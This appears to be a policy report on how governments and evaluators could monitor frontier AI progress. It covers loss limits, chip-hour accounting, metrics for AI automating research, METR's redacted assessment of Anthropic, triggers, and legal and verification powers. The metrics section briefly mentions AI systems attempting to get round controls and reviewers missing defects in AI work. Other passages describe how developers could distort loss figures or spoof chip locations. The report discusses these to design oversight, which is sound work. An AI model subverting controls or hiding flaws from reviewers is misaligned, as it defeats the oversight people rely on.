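Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70 but says he doesn't know what they will be. OpenAI would go from 0.76 to that range in about five to six months at the new rate, compared with roughly three years at the old one. If companies again published their losses nine months late, a company could pass through the whole range before outsiders knew it had entered.

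A shared limit also has to be measured in the same unit at each company. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's tokenizer splits text into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers Anthropic's loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 90. The model that splits the passage into 100 tokens has a log-perplexity of 0.90, while the one that splits it into 130 has a log-perplexity of 0.69 and appears to be inside Pachocki's range. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens removes the problem, and OpenAI staff replied that such an adjustment would be easy.

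Deliberate distortion is harder to deal with. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It could be very capable, but its log-perplexity is infinite because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero. A developer could distort the number more subtly by adding a final step that takes a tenth of the probability away from every token and spreads it evenly over the vocabulary. This would raise log-perplexity by up to 0.105, which is most of the fall since February, without changing how the model ranks tokens. An evaluator with access to the model could detect the extra step, but not from the published number alone.

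In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman objects to any limit on loss, because researchers would keep finding better methods while they waited. A company could then jump ahead when the limit rose, and so could anyone who stole the methods. Stein-Perlman prefers caps on compute. Davidmanheim thinks loss is harder to game than most alternatives but agrees that a limit on pretraining alone is not enough.

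Ivanov's study estimates how much progress such a limit would miss, using 19 open reasoning models released over 18 months. It predicts each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its release date and the loss of its base model, the version that has only been pretrained. At a fixed loss, scores rose 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of the progress (95% interval 35 to 75%) would have continued without any change in loss.

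On those figures, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. The real slowdown would probably be smaller, because companies would move staff and chips to work the limit didn't cover.

### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises three drawbacks he sees in using it as a limit. Loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning. Companies can change the measured loss by changing how they train a model or format the test. A limit would also push them towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Lorica adds that Kaplan shares Stein-Perlman's worry about what developers would do in the meantime.

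Kaplan's main evidence on the first point compares OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal capability index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on the index. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, so a limit on loss would have treated the two models alike. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but also a lower index score.

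Loss is still informative about capability when post-training is similar. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, neither of which is a reasoning model, loss fell by 0.028 and the capability score rose by 10 points. At that rate, OpenAI's fall of 0.12 since February would correspond to a gain of about 40 points. If that scale is similar to the Epoch Capabilities Index, this is about 2.4 years of frontier progress at the 16.6 points a year that Ivanov cites. One pair of models can't establish a conversion rate between loss and points, but the comparison shows how odd it is that the capability indices didn't rise faster.

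Techkoll describes a possible explanation from METR's researchers. Models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, and getting better at this can raise benchmark scores even when loss hardly changes. If OpenAI's earlier gains came mostly from using tokens better and its 2026 gains mostly from pretraining, capability could have risen at a steady rate throughout. METR offered this as a hypothesis in a research note, which gets less review than its reports. Retesting old and new models with equal token budgets would be a good way to check the hypothesis.

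Each measure showed a change that the other did not. Loss barely moved when reasoning models arrived in 2024, and the indices stayed on trend when pretraining sped up in 2026. Kaplan therefore wants to combine several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic plans to share data with OpenAI and others. For now, outsiders can compare only the slopes of the loss curves, because each company measures loss with its own code.

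Outsiders can misjudge training compute too. According to Radar Digital, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, but Vladimir Nesov had put one Claude line at about 3 × 10^26. This weakens the case for the compute caps Stein-Perlman prefers, because a regulator who relied on a guess like Nesov's could have set a cap too high to restrict most of these models. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, quoted by Mowshowitz, prefers loss to compute for a related reason: much of the recent acceleration seems to come from getting more out of each FLOP.

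The two figures are most useful together. If a company reported both loss and FLOP for every model, a monitor could begin to calculate the company's compute efficiency gain instead of inferring it from benchmark scores years later.

### How much of the research AI does

Loss and compute describe the models a company has already trained. Other internal measures, which track how the company makes its models, could give earlier warning if AI starts to speed up research.

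In September 2026, Anthropic published its three measures (AI's share of research, oversight of AI agents and use of compute) and its own current figures for them. In *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, Wheatley (2026) explains that Anthropic wants to know whether AI is moving from collaborating with researchers to leading them, for example by choosing research directions. Oversight gets harder as agents hand dozens of tasks to other agents.

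AI's share of research is probably the most informative of the three and the hardest to define. Companies often report how much of their code AI writes, but research also includes choosing experiments, waiting for them to run and interpreting the results. If coding takes 40% of a research team's time and AI reduces that to nothing, the team works at most 1.67 times as fast, because the other 60% remains.

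*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes 14 metrics and recommends using them together. The table shows some of them, with the paper's estimate of how much work each would take.

| Metric | What it would record | Effort for the company | Who else should track or receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute distribution | Chips used for each purpose | Low | Governments, in confidence; outside researchers, from public sources |
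| Capital share | Part of research spending that doesn't go to staff | Low | Governments, in confidence |
| Researcher headcount | Number of research staff | Low | Outside researchers, from public sources |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Which important choices AI makes or shapes | Low to moderate | Governments, in confidence |
| Researchers' time | Hours spent on each kind of work | Moderate | Outside groups could supply the software |
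| Subversion incidents | Attempts by AI systems to get round controls | Moderate | Governments, in confidence |
| Oversight retrospectives | Defects in AI's work that reviewers missed | High | — |

These metrics have to be read together because most of them can change for reasons other than automation. Capital share rises when AI replaces researchers, but it also rises when a company buys more chips and hires at the usual pace. If capital share went up while headcount fell and researchers spent more of their time checking AI's work, automation would be a much better explanation.

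Chan and colleagues also discuss the oversight gap, their term for the difference between how much oversight research needs and how much it gets. Automation can widen the gap by producing more code and experiments than people can review. It can also narrow the gap, because AI agents leave detailed logs and can be monitored constantly, which people would object to. Chan and colleagues would worry if a company began using AI for more high-stakes decisions while the number of defects in AI's work was rising.

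They also want companies to measure safety research separately. If AI makes it much easier to improve models than to make them safe, a company-wide figure would hide the difference. Staff surveys are an easy way to start, although people can misjudge how much faster AI makes them. Randomised trials, in which some researchers work with AI and some without, would be more reliable but take far more effort.

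### Chip-hours by purpose

Anthropic describes compute as "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. An inspector can compare a company's record of what its chips did with the number of chips it owns. A useful record would list every large job with its start and end times, the type and number of chips, the number format and the purpose. The record should distinguish between pretraining, generating attempts for reinforcement learning, training on those attempts, experiments, safety work, use by staff and use by customers.

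Logged use and reported downtime have to add up to the total chip-hours available. A company with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Suppose the log accounts for 60 million and the company reports that chips were idle or under repair for another 5 million. That leaves 7 million chip-hours unexplained. If the chips were H100s running at 40% utilisation, those hours would be enough for a training run of about 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold. A gap of about 10% is therefore too large for an inspector to accept as a rounding error.

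Electricity bills are another check, because a chip training a model draws much more power than an idle one. But the bills can't show what the chip was working on. A company could record a training run as "experiments", so inspectors would need to pick some jobs at random and look at the code and results.

Compute allocation can also reveal a change of direction before it shows up in any model. If the share of chip-hours going to reinforcement learning doubled in one quarter, a monitor would know to expect gains that loss doesn't measure. If staff use grew much faster than headcount, AI would probably be doing more of the research. Neither sign shows much about how well the work is going, so a monitor should treat them as reasons to look more closely.

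### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From August to October 2026, METR used Anthropic's internal data, scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff to study whether AI was speeding up the company's research. It found a twofold speed-up on well-specified tasks. According to Globaia, METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, with substantial uncertainty. On that estimate, AI alone raised the pace about 1.8 times. Applying the same share to METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times gives 1.24 to 2.6 times.

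METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. It found that AI was mainly helping researchers and could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, though researchers described "signs of life". Outsiders could not have learned this from released models, which is a good reason to put evaluators inside companies.

The terms of access let Anthropic redact any non-public information from what METR shared with others. Anthropic removed most of the key evidence, saying this was to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. It shared its highest-level conclusions freely and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

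A reader can therefore learn what METR concluded but can't check the reasoning. This matters more because, according to METR, much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to combine it.

The redactions cover one of the main disputed points, nostalgebraist's suggestion that Anthropic was catching up with OpenAI on reinforcement learning. METR agrees that causes other than AI assistance probably mattered in late 2025, but *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) notes that Anthropic removed the details. Readers therefore cannot find out whether a catch-up explains the early part of the break.

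Davidson faces the same difficulty in forecasting what comes next. The pace of progress at Anthropic doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the view that extra research labour is nearly useless without more chips. A compute shortage could still limit the speed-up later. METR saw no sign that serious bottlenecks would arise in the next 12 months but wasn't confident, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

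Outsiders have tried to infer the rest. dprkay used the dates on METR's published chart to infer that two unnamed models were probably versions of ones already on sale. Nathan Calvin, quoted by Mowshowitz, strongly suspected that the full report contained Anthropic's loss figures, though he had no inside information. Anthropic published its loss curve about a month after METR's report, which suggests that this kind of information, at least, was less sensitive than the company's earlier silence implied.

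### What companies can safely disclose

Anthropic's reason for redacting deserves some weight. If a company publishes a technique that makes training cheaper, every competitor can use it, and AI progress speeds up further. A regulator who wants slower progress therefore also has reason to protect such secrets. But a company that only wants to stay ahead could use the same argument, and readers can't tell which motive is behind a redaction.

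Information about results reveals less to competitors than information about methods. OpenAI's loss figures showed competitors that it had made a large advance in pretraining, and perhaps encouraged them to look for one, but did not show how OpenAI had done it. Total FLOP and chip-hours by purpose would also reveal little about methods. But a list of what each large experiment tested would be very useful to a rival and mean little to the public.

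A monitoring regime could therefore give different groups different records. The public would get each model's loss and total FLOP within weeks of the end of pretraining. A regulator would get quarterly figures on chip-hours by purpose and AI's share of research. Evaluators working inside the company would see the experiments and code, and confirm that the other records were accurate.

Delaying publication would protect companies better, but it would also hide recent progress from the public. At OpenAI's recent rate, log-perplexity falls by about 0.08 in six months, as much as the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If companies insist on a public delay, the regulator should still receive its copy on time.

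Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could publish totals for the whole industry. With only a few companies, a total protects each company's information less than it appears to. If three companies report their research compute and the government publishes the sum, each can subtract its own figure and learn how much the other two used together. Publishing percentage changes would reveal less, but readers wouldn't learn how much compute the companies used.

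Evaluators also need to know before they start what they will be allowed to publish. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to its own risk-assessment teams'. It expects them to verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measures such as its own three. This should let evaluators see more, but what they can tell the public depends on the redaction terms, which a company could still set case by case.

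A short list of figures that the company can't redact would help. For an assessment like METR's, it could include the loss and FLOP of each model, the change in the company's rate of progress, and the estimated share of that change due to each cause. The list should be ready before the evaluators arrive, because afterwards the company will know which figures are embarrassing.

Evaluators should also make some of the measurements themselves. For loss, they could keep a private collection of recent text, run each base model on it and report the loss per character. If several companies agreed to the same test, outsiders could compare the companies' loss levels as well as their slopes. The evaluators would have to replace the text regularly, before it entered training data, and run the old and new collections side by side to keep the series continuous.

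## Setting indicators, triggers and legal powers

Loss figures, chip-hours and test scores are of little use to a regulator who hasn't decided which changes in them matter. In a working regime, every indicator has an owner, a reporting interval and a trigger, which is a change large enough to start a review. Officials also decide in advance what a review can lead to. US defence and intelligence agencies spent years trying to build a similar system for technology in general, with mixed results.

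### Earlier technology-watch programmes

In 2007 the US Defense Department commissioned Signtific, an online platform for discussing the future of science and technology. It then asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, how to build a permanent forecasting system. The Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) argues that forecasting is mainly valuable for reducing surprise, even if its predictions are inaccurate. It advises forecasters to track whatever helps or holds back a technology and to keep every old forecast so that others can score it. It mainly targets technologies that few people mention, which the Council thought existing systems were likely to miss.

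The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies—Report 2* (2010) found Signtific's output "of no use" for forecasting disruptive technologies. The data had too little detail, and nobody had recorded which regions or cultures the ideas came from.

The committee recommended that forecasters instead describe a harmful future, work backwards to the steps that would have to come first, and watch for those steps. Intelligence analysts and a novelist had imagined airliners as weapons years before September 2001, but nobody had a system for tracking signs such as student pilots who didn't want to learn to land.

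IARPA, which funds research for US intelligence agencies, tried a more automated approach from 2011 to 2017. Its *Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition (FUSE) Program* was based on the hypothesis that emerging technologies leave traces in papers and patents. Klavans, Boyack and Murdick (2020) write in *A Novel Approach to Predicting Exceptional Growth in Research* that the hardest part was defining success. Dewey Murdick was the programme's first manager.

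After consulting likely users, the FUSE team settled on a minimum standard. At least 33% of the topics on a list had to become prominent, and the list had to include at least 50% of all the topics that did. Suppose 100 topics become prominent and a list of 150 contains 50 of them. Weather forecasters would score the list like this:

hits ÷ (hits + false alarms + misses) = 50 ÷ (50 + 100 + 50) = 25%

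That is slightly better than three-day forecasts of extreme weather usually achieve, so even a good technology watch produces two false alarms for every hit.

Klavans and colleagues then sorted tens of millions of papers into about 100,000 research communities and predicted which would grow exceptionally over three years. They passed the 25% mark in six of nine fields. Eight of their ten leading computing forecasts for 2014 came true, including software-defined networks and the internet of things.

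Klavans and colleagues' top ten AI forecasts for 2018 included image captioning, word embeddings and networks that generate images. No label on the list mentioned Transformers or large language models. They planned to score the list once they had data for 2021, but Gracia (2026), in *Sealed bets on emerging research topics*, looked for the result and didn't find one. Counting papers measures researchers' attention, and an enabler that a company keeps private may get no attention. Publication counts can suggest candidates for a monitor to examine, but they can't replace tests of finished models.

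### The 2021 proposal for monitoring AI

The case for governments to monitor AI continuously goes back to *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021). Governments were learning about AI by convening experts when a problem came up, which was too slow. Whittlestone and Clark wanted them to measure AI systems and research regularly, as they already measured inflation and traffic.

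Whittlestone and Clark based their proposal on a US government test of face recognition. In 2018 a research project found that commercial systems worked less well for some genders and skin types. The National Institute of Standards and Technology then tested more than a hundred systems and found large differences between demographic groups. Whittlestone and Clark proposed running such tests continuously. They also suggested watching inputs. A sharp fall in the cost of useful datasets, for example, might mean that new products were close.

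They advised governments to set the goals and keep the core data and tools in-house, while contracting out some of the technical work. They also thought governments should rely on what an ordinary customer could see and not seek privileged access to companies' internal information. The second recommendation now looks mistaken, because the clearest evidence of OpenAI's 2026 pretraining break was inside the company.

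Much of what they proposed now exists, including the government AI institutes and the EU's AI Office. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023) examined which gaps the British government was best placed to fill. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), Finland and Norway are leading an initiative, signed by 20 other countries and supported by the EU, for an international body to monitor AI safety.

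Whittlestone and Clark predicted that if governments did too little, the private sector would probably fund monitoring that served narrow commercial interests. They were partly right. Independent groups such as Epoch AI and METR produce the best-known public measures, but AI companies decide much of what those groups can see.

### Choosing indicators, owners and intervals

A regulator can build the regime in six steps:

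1. Name the decisions that monitoring could change, such as lowering a compute threshold, and work backwards to the changes that would justify each one.
2. Choose at least one indicator for each layer between the chip and the finished capability.
3. Give each indicator one owner, who can get the data without relying on a company's goodwill.
4. Set the reporting interval according to how fast the indicator moves.
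5. Keep a list of candidate enablers and replicate the promising ones at increasing scale.
6. Set the triggers and the possible outcomes of a review before the data arrive.

The table gives a possible starting set. The trigger levels are rough, and the regulator should adjust them after testing the regime on past years.

| Layer | Indicator | Owner | Interval | Trigger for review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
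| Chips and memory | Memory stacks shipped and packaging capacity | Export-control office | Quarterly | Expected chip supply rises by a quarter |
| Links between sites | Capacity between known AI data centres | Telecoms regulator | Quarterly | A new link lets two large sites train together |
| Training software | Speed and loss on a fixed training job | Public research institute | Quarterly | 1.3-fold gain on the same chips |
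| Data | Gain from new datasets, and suppliers' revenue by subject | Public research institute | Yearly for gains, quarterly for revenue | Twofold gain, or spending on a sensitive subject doubles |
| Running models | Cost per completed task | Public research institute | Monthly | Costs fall twice as fast as in the previous year |
| Finished capability | Each company's scores, with old and new scaffolds | Government AI institute | At each major release | Two models in a row beat the old trend's 90% range |
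| Company records | Loss, training FLOP and chip-hours by purpose | Company, with evaluators checking | After each pretraining run, and quarterly | Loss falls twice as fast, or 10% of chip-hours are unexplained |

The interval between readings matters most for indicators that change quickly. METR's time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, so it grows tenfold between yearly readings but only 1.8-fold between quarterly ones. Sarma and colleagues warn that if transformative capabilities arrive in the late 2020s, annual assessments will be too slow to inform decisions. They would rather combine several imperfect signals than rely on a single measure.

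The indicators should also cover improvements that don't come from the model itself. Goemans and colleagues call for better measures of these gains and for monitoring after release. They suggest testing what someone with given resources could get out of a model in a given time, because the absolute limit of what a model can do is increasingly hard to find. The government institute could report two results for each model, one for a lone user with $1,000 and one for a skilled team with $1 million.

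A review can lead to a request for company records, a replication, new capability tests, a change to a threshold, or limits on a model's release. Stronger measures should require more evidence. One unusual reading is enough to ask a company for data, but the regulator should have a second kind of record that supports the same conclusion before restricting a model.

### Setting triggers early enough

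Sarma and colleagues suggest rethinking any plan that assumes slow progress if AI systems can complete multiweek software projects by themselves, or if AI substantially automates more than 50% of AI research. These are useful milestones, but a regulator who waits for one to arrive will respond too late. For a quantity that grows steadily, the trigger has to be lower:

trigger level = level of concern ÷ 2^(lead time ÷ doubling time)

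A multiweek project takes at least 80 hours, or two working weeks. If officials need two months to detect a change and six to respond, the lead time is eight months, or 2.2 doublings, so the trigger should be about 17 hours. The best public models had reached 27 hours by November 2026, so the review should have started before then. Officials may have more time than this calculation implies, because METR's figure is for tasks with checkable answers and a 50% success rate, and real projects are messier. But they would need evidence of that before delaying the review.

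Frequent checks also produce more false alarms. Suppose eight indicators report every quarter, and each reading has a 5% chance of crossing its trigger by chance. The regulator would start an average of 1.6 unnecessary reviews a year. Requiring two such readings in a row would cut this to about one every 12 years, if the errors were independent, but would delay every real alarm by three months. A sensible compromise is to request data after the first reading and wait for the second before doing anything more burdensome.

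### Why most alarms are false

This problem is harder for the list of candidate enablers, because very few candidates matter. Suppose a monitor collects 1,000 signals a year from papers, release notes and job advertisements, and 5 of them are important. A first screen catches 80% of the important signals and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It therefore flags 4 important signals and about 50 unimportant ones, so only about 7% of the flagged signals are important.

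A second, more expensive test makes the list usable. The table assumes that this test passes 90% of the real enablers and 10% of the false alarms.

| Stage | Important enablers | Others | Share that matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All signals | 5 | 995 | 0.5% |
| After the first screen | 4 | 50 | 7% |
| After the second test | 3.6 | 5 | 42% |

For a training technique, the second test can be a set of small training runs. Training models with the old and new versions of the technique at 10^19, 10^20 and 10^21 FLOP costs about $4,600 at $3 per H100-hour, before any tuning. Testing all 54 alarms this way would cost $250,000. The monitor could then test the nine or so alarms that pass at 10^22 FLOP for another $360,000, whereas testing every alarm at all four sizes would cost $2.5 million.

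The monitor should keep any technique whose gain increases with scale, even if the technique does badly in the smallest training run. To assess some candidates, such as a new memory chip, the monitor needs to do an engineering calculation or ask the manufacturer instead of using a training run.

Because the second test is fairly cheap, the first screen can be looser. If the first screen caught 95% of important enablers and wrongly flagged 15% of the rest, the total cost would rise from about $0.6 million to $1.5 million a year. The monitor would find about 0.7 more important enablers a year, at roughly $1.3 million for each additional one. That seems a reasonable price for a government trying to keep its compute threshold up to date.

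These figures apply only if the two tests fail for different reasons. If a technique looks good in a paper because the baseline was weak, and the monitor uses the same baseline, the second test will repeat the error. The replication team should choose its own baseline and tune the old method as carefully as the new one.

AI models could do the first screening cheaply, but their skill at scientific reasoning doesn't reliably carry over to predicting results (*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, 2026). A monitor should test an AI screen on past cases before trusting it, as with any other screen.

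### Backtesting without hindsight

A backtest applies the regime's rules to past data to see what they would have caught. Whoever designs the rules can easily bias the test by accident, because they already know which enablers mattered.

Gracia's protocol for judging lists of emerging research topics deals with this by fixing four things before anyone can know the outcome:

- the date on which the list is made
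- the full set of candidates
- the rule for deciding which ones succeeded
- the comparison with a random choice from the same candidates

The list has a fixed length, so nobody can extend it until it contains a success. A published digital fingerprint of the file proves later that the list hasn't changed. In Gracia's trial on medical research, a topic succeeded if its yearly number of papers tripled within three years and reached 100. It failed if the number fell by 30%.

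How good Gracia's software looks depends heavily on the comparison. It filled 120 places on past lists and found 85 successes. Random choices from all medical topics would have found 1.8, which makes the software look 47 times better than chance. But the software first narrows the field to a shortlist, and random choices from that shortlist would have found 26.7, so its ranking is only about three times better than chance. Outsiders can't fully check even that figure, because Gracia's company owns the software and doesn't publish how it works, but the protocol is useful whether or not the software is.

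Gracia also describes how information from the future leaked into one test, which judged topics from 2021 using data up to 2025. Those data included the later decline in COVID-19 papers, and without them the new version of the software did far worse. Klavans and colleagues found a less obvious leak in their own work. A map of research built in 2018 used later citations to sort papers from 2014, which seems to have created small communities that nobody could have seen in 2014.

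To apply this to AI enablers, a monitor could take the end of each year from 2017 to 2023 as a cut-off. The candidates would be every technique in that year's main conference papers and software releases, and the screen would pick 20 of them. A technique would count as a success if at least two leading open models used it within three years and a replication confirmed a worthwhile gain. Barnett's catalogue of 36 techniques could supply some of the successes, but the monitor would also need all the candidates that did not succeed.

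The backtest should use saved copies of the old documents, because databases change. An AI screen would have to use a model whose training data ended before the cut-off, because more recent text shows that FlashAttention succeeded.

Even a clean backtest has limited precision. At 5 important enablers a year, a seven-year backtest would include 35. If the screen caught 28 of them, its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 90%. The monitor should therefore also seal a new list each year and score it three years later.

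### Powers to get data and change the rules

The EU has the most complete set of legal powers. A developer must notify the AI Office within two weeks of a model crossing the 10^25 threshold, or of learning that it will, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The developer can argue that its model is an exception that poses no systemic risk. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

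The Commission can also apply the stricter rules to a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. This power best suits a regime based on several indicators, because officials can act on test results without first changing the law.

Changing the threshold takes longer. The European Commission's *Article 51* requires the Commission to amend it when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. Under Article 97, it must consult national experts, and the European Parliament and the member states then have three months to object. Either can extend that period by another three months. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold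 a year, it will fall 1.8-fold in three months and 3.2-fold in six, so the Commission should base the new threshold on the compute it expects to be needed when the change takes effect.

"State of the art" could also justify moving the threshold in either direction. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it if the purpose is to cover every model with a certain dangerous ability, while growth in training runs is a reason to raise it if the purpose is to cover only the leading models. The Commission would do well to say which purpose the threshold serves before a review begins.

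The amended AI Act also still excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A company that used a powerful model only for its own research could argue that much of the law did not yet apply.

American state laws rely more on disclosure. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. They must also regularly send the state summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, which could reveal something about unreleased models. From 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

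New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's law is the first state law to require annual independent audits, which begin in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Audits are the most promising of these duties for tracking enablers because an auditor could check a company's records of training FLOP, number formats and chip-hours, if the audit rules required it, whereas incident reports describe what went wrong.

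At the federal level, the commitments are voluntary. Six companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). None of the three major proposals before Congress is law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

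| Rule | Main source of information | Binding? | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notices from developers and the Commission's own evaluations | Yes | Yes, by restricting access to the market |
| California SB 53 | Published frameworks, incident reports and risk summaries | Yes | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Published frameworks and incident reports | From 2027 | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual independent audits | Audits from 2028 | No |
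| Federal commitments | Outside auditors | No | No |
| Bills in Congress | Government evaluations | Not yet law | Yes, if passed |

One of the bills, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside companies, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. At METR's current doubling time, time horizons would grow 32-fold in that period. A regulator waiting for new powers could begin with the public indicators, since running a fixed training job or saving a price list doesn't require a new law.

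### Checking international agreements

Domestic powers apply only within a country's borders, so if two governments agreed to limit large training runs, each would want proof that the other was complying. Scher and Thiergart divide verification into finding the chips, showing that nobody is using them for a forbidden run, and making sure that inspectors test the real model.

Inspectors could count chips and install cameras immediately, if governments let them in. Future chips could confirm their location by answering signals from servers around the world, because the delay in each reply limits how far away the chip can be. But anyone who extracted the secret key that identifies a chip could make that chip appear to be somewhere else.

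A country could show what its chips are doing by declaring all its workloads and letting the other side rerun a sample. This would require a data centre that both sides trust not to leak secrets, and none exists yet. For model tests, a protected area of the chip could run only code that both sides had approved and confirm that the tested model is the one in use. Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips are secure enough to withstand a determined government. Interviews and whistleblower programmes need much less new technology.

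*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) grades 35 possible measures by how ready the technology is. It estimates that 15 face no technical obstacle, including tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres and requiring companies to report capabilities. Another 12 need significant work. The remaining 8, such as location tracking built into chips, don't yet have working prototypes. A government that may want these measures in 2030 would have to start funding their development now.

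### Early warning or resilience first

The strongest case for early monitoring comes from people who think governments may one day need to stop AI development. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that governments could lose that option before they decide to use it. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it. The parameters of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk. Once a dangerous model exists, its developer could not prove to a rival country that every copy was gone.

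Some changes would be harder to undo than others. A government could restore trust in a chip-monitoring system after someone cheated, but it couldn't make researchers forget a more efficient training method. Barnett also thinks no reliable sign would show when governments were about to lose the option to intervene. They should therefore track chips, keep chip production concentrated and require companies to report capabilities now, while these steps are fairly easy.

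This argument is a problem for any regime based on triggers. If no indicator can show that the point of no return is near, waiting for one is a mistake. But without such an indicator, governments also can't tell when they have done enough, and the same reasoning could support ever stricter measures. Barnett's case is most convincing for measures that cost little and keep options open, such as a register of chips, and weaker for restricting research today.

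In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously. But they think how fast AI affects society will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capability. They call for institutional reform and describe societal resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, as the most neglected defence against AI risks.

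Resilience has an advantage over monitoring because it doesn't depend on spotting the right enabler. In the screening example, the two tests together miss 1.4 of the 5 important enablers each year. A hospital that can restore its computers from backups is safer whether attackers used a new scaffold, a stolen model or cheaper inference. Goemans and colleagues also want more resilience, but as a complement to rules for models, companies, AI agents and cloud providers.

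The disagreement depends partly on how soon harm follows a new capability. If organisations adopt AI slowly, society has time to prepare. Criminals may move faster, since a small group doesn't have to retrain staff or pass an audit before using a new tool. Some harms would also leave little chance of recovery, and it is hard to say how society could be resilient to a model that rapidly builds stronger models.

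A regulator can divide its effort according to how many people could already produce a given capability. If open models and public scaffolds are enough to produce it, detection won't stop its spread, and money for backups, software repairs and disease surveillance will do more good. Monitoring is still useful then, because the regulator can use falling costs to estimate roughly how long defenders have left. If the capability still needs a very large training run, the regulator has to watch only a few companies, and early warning can change what they do.
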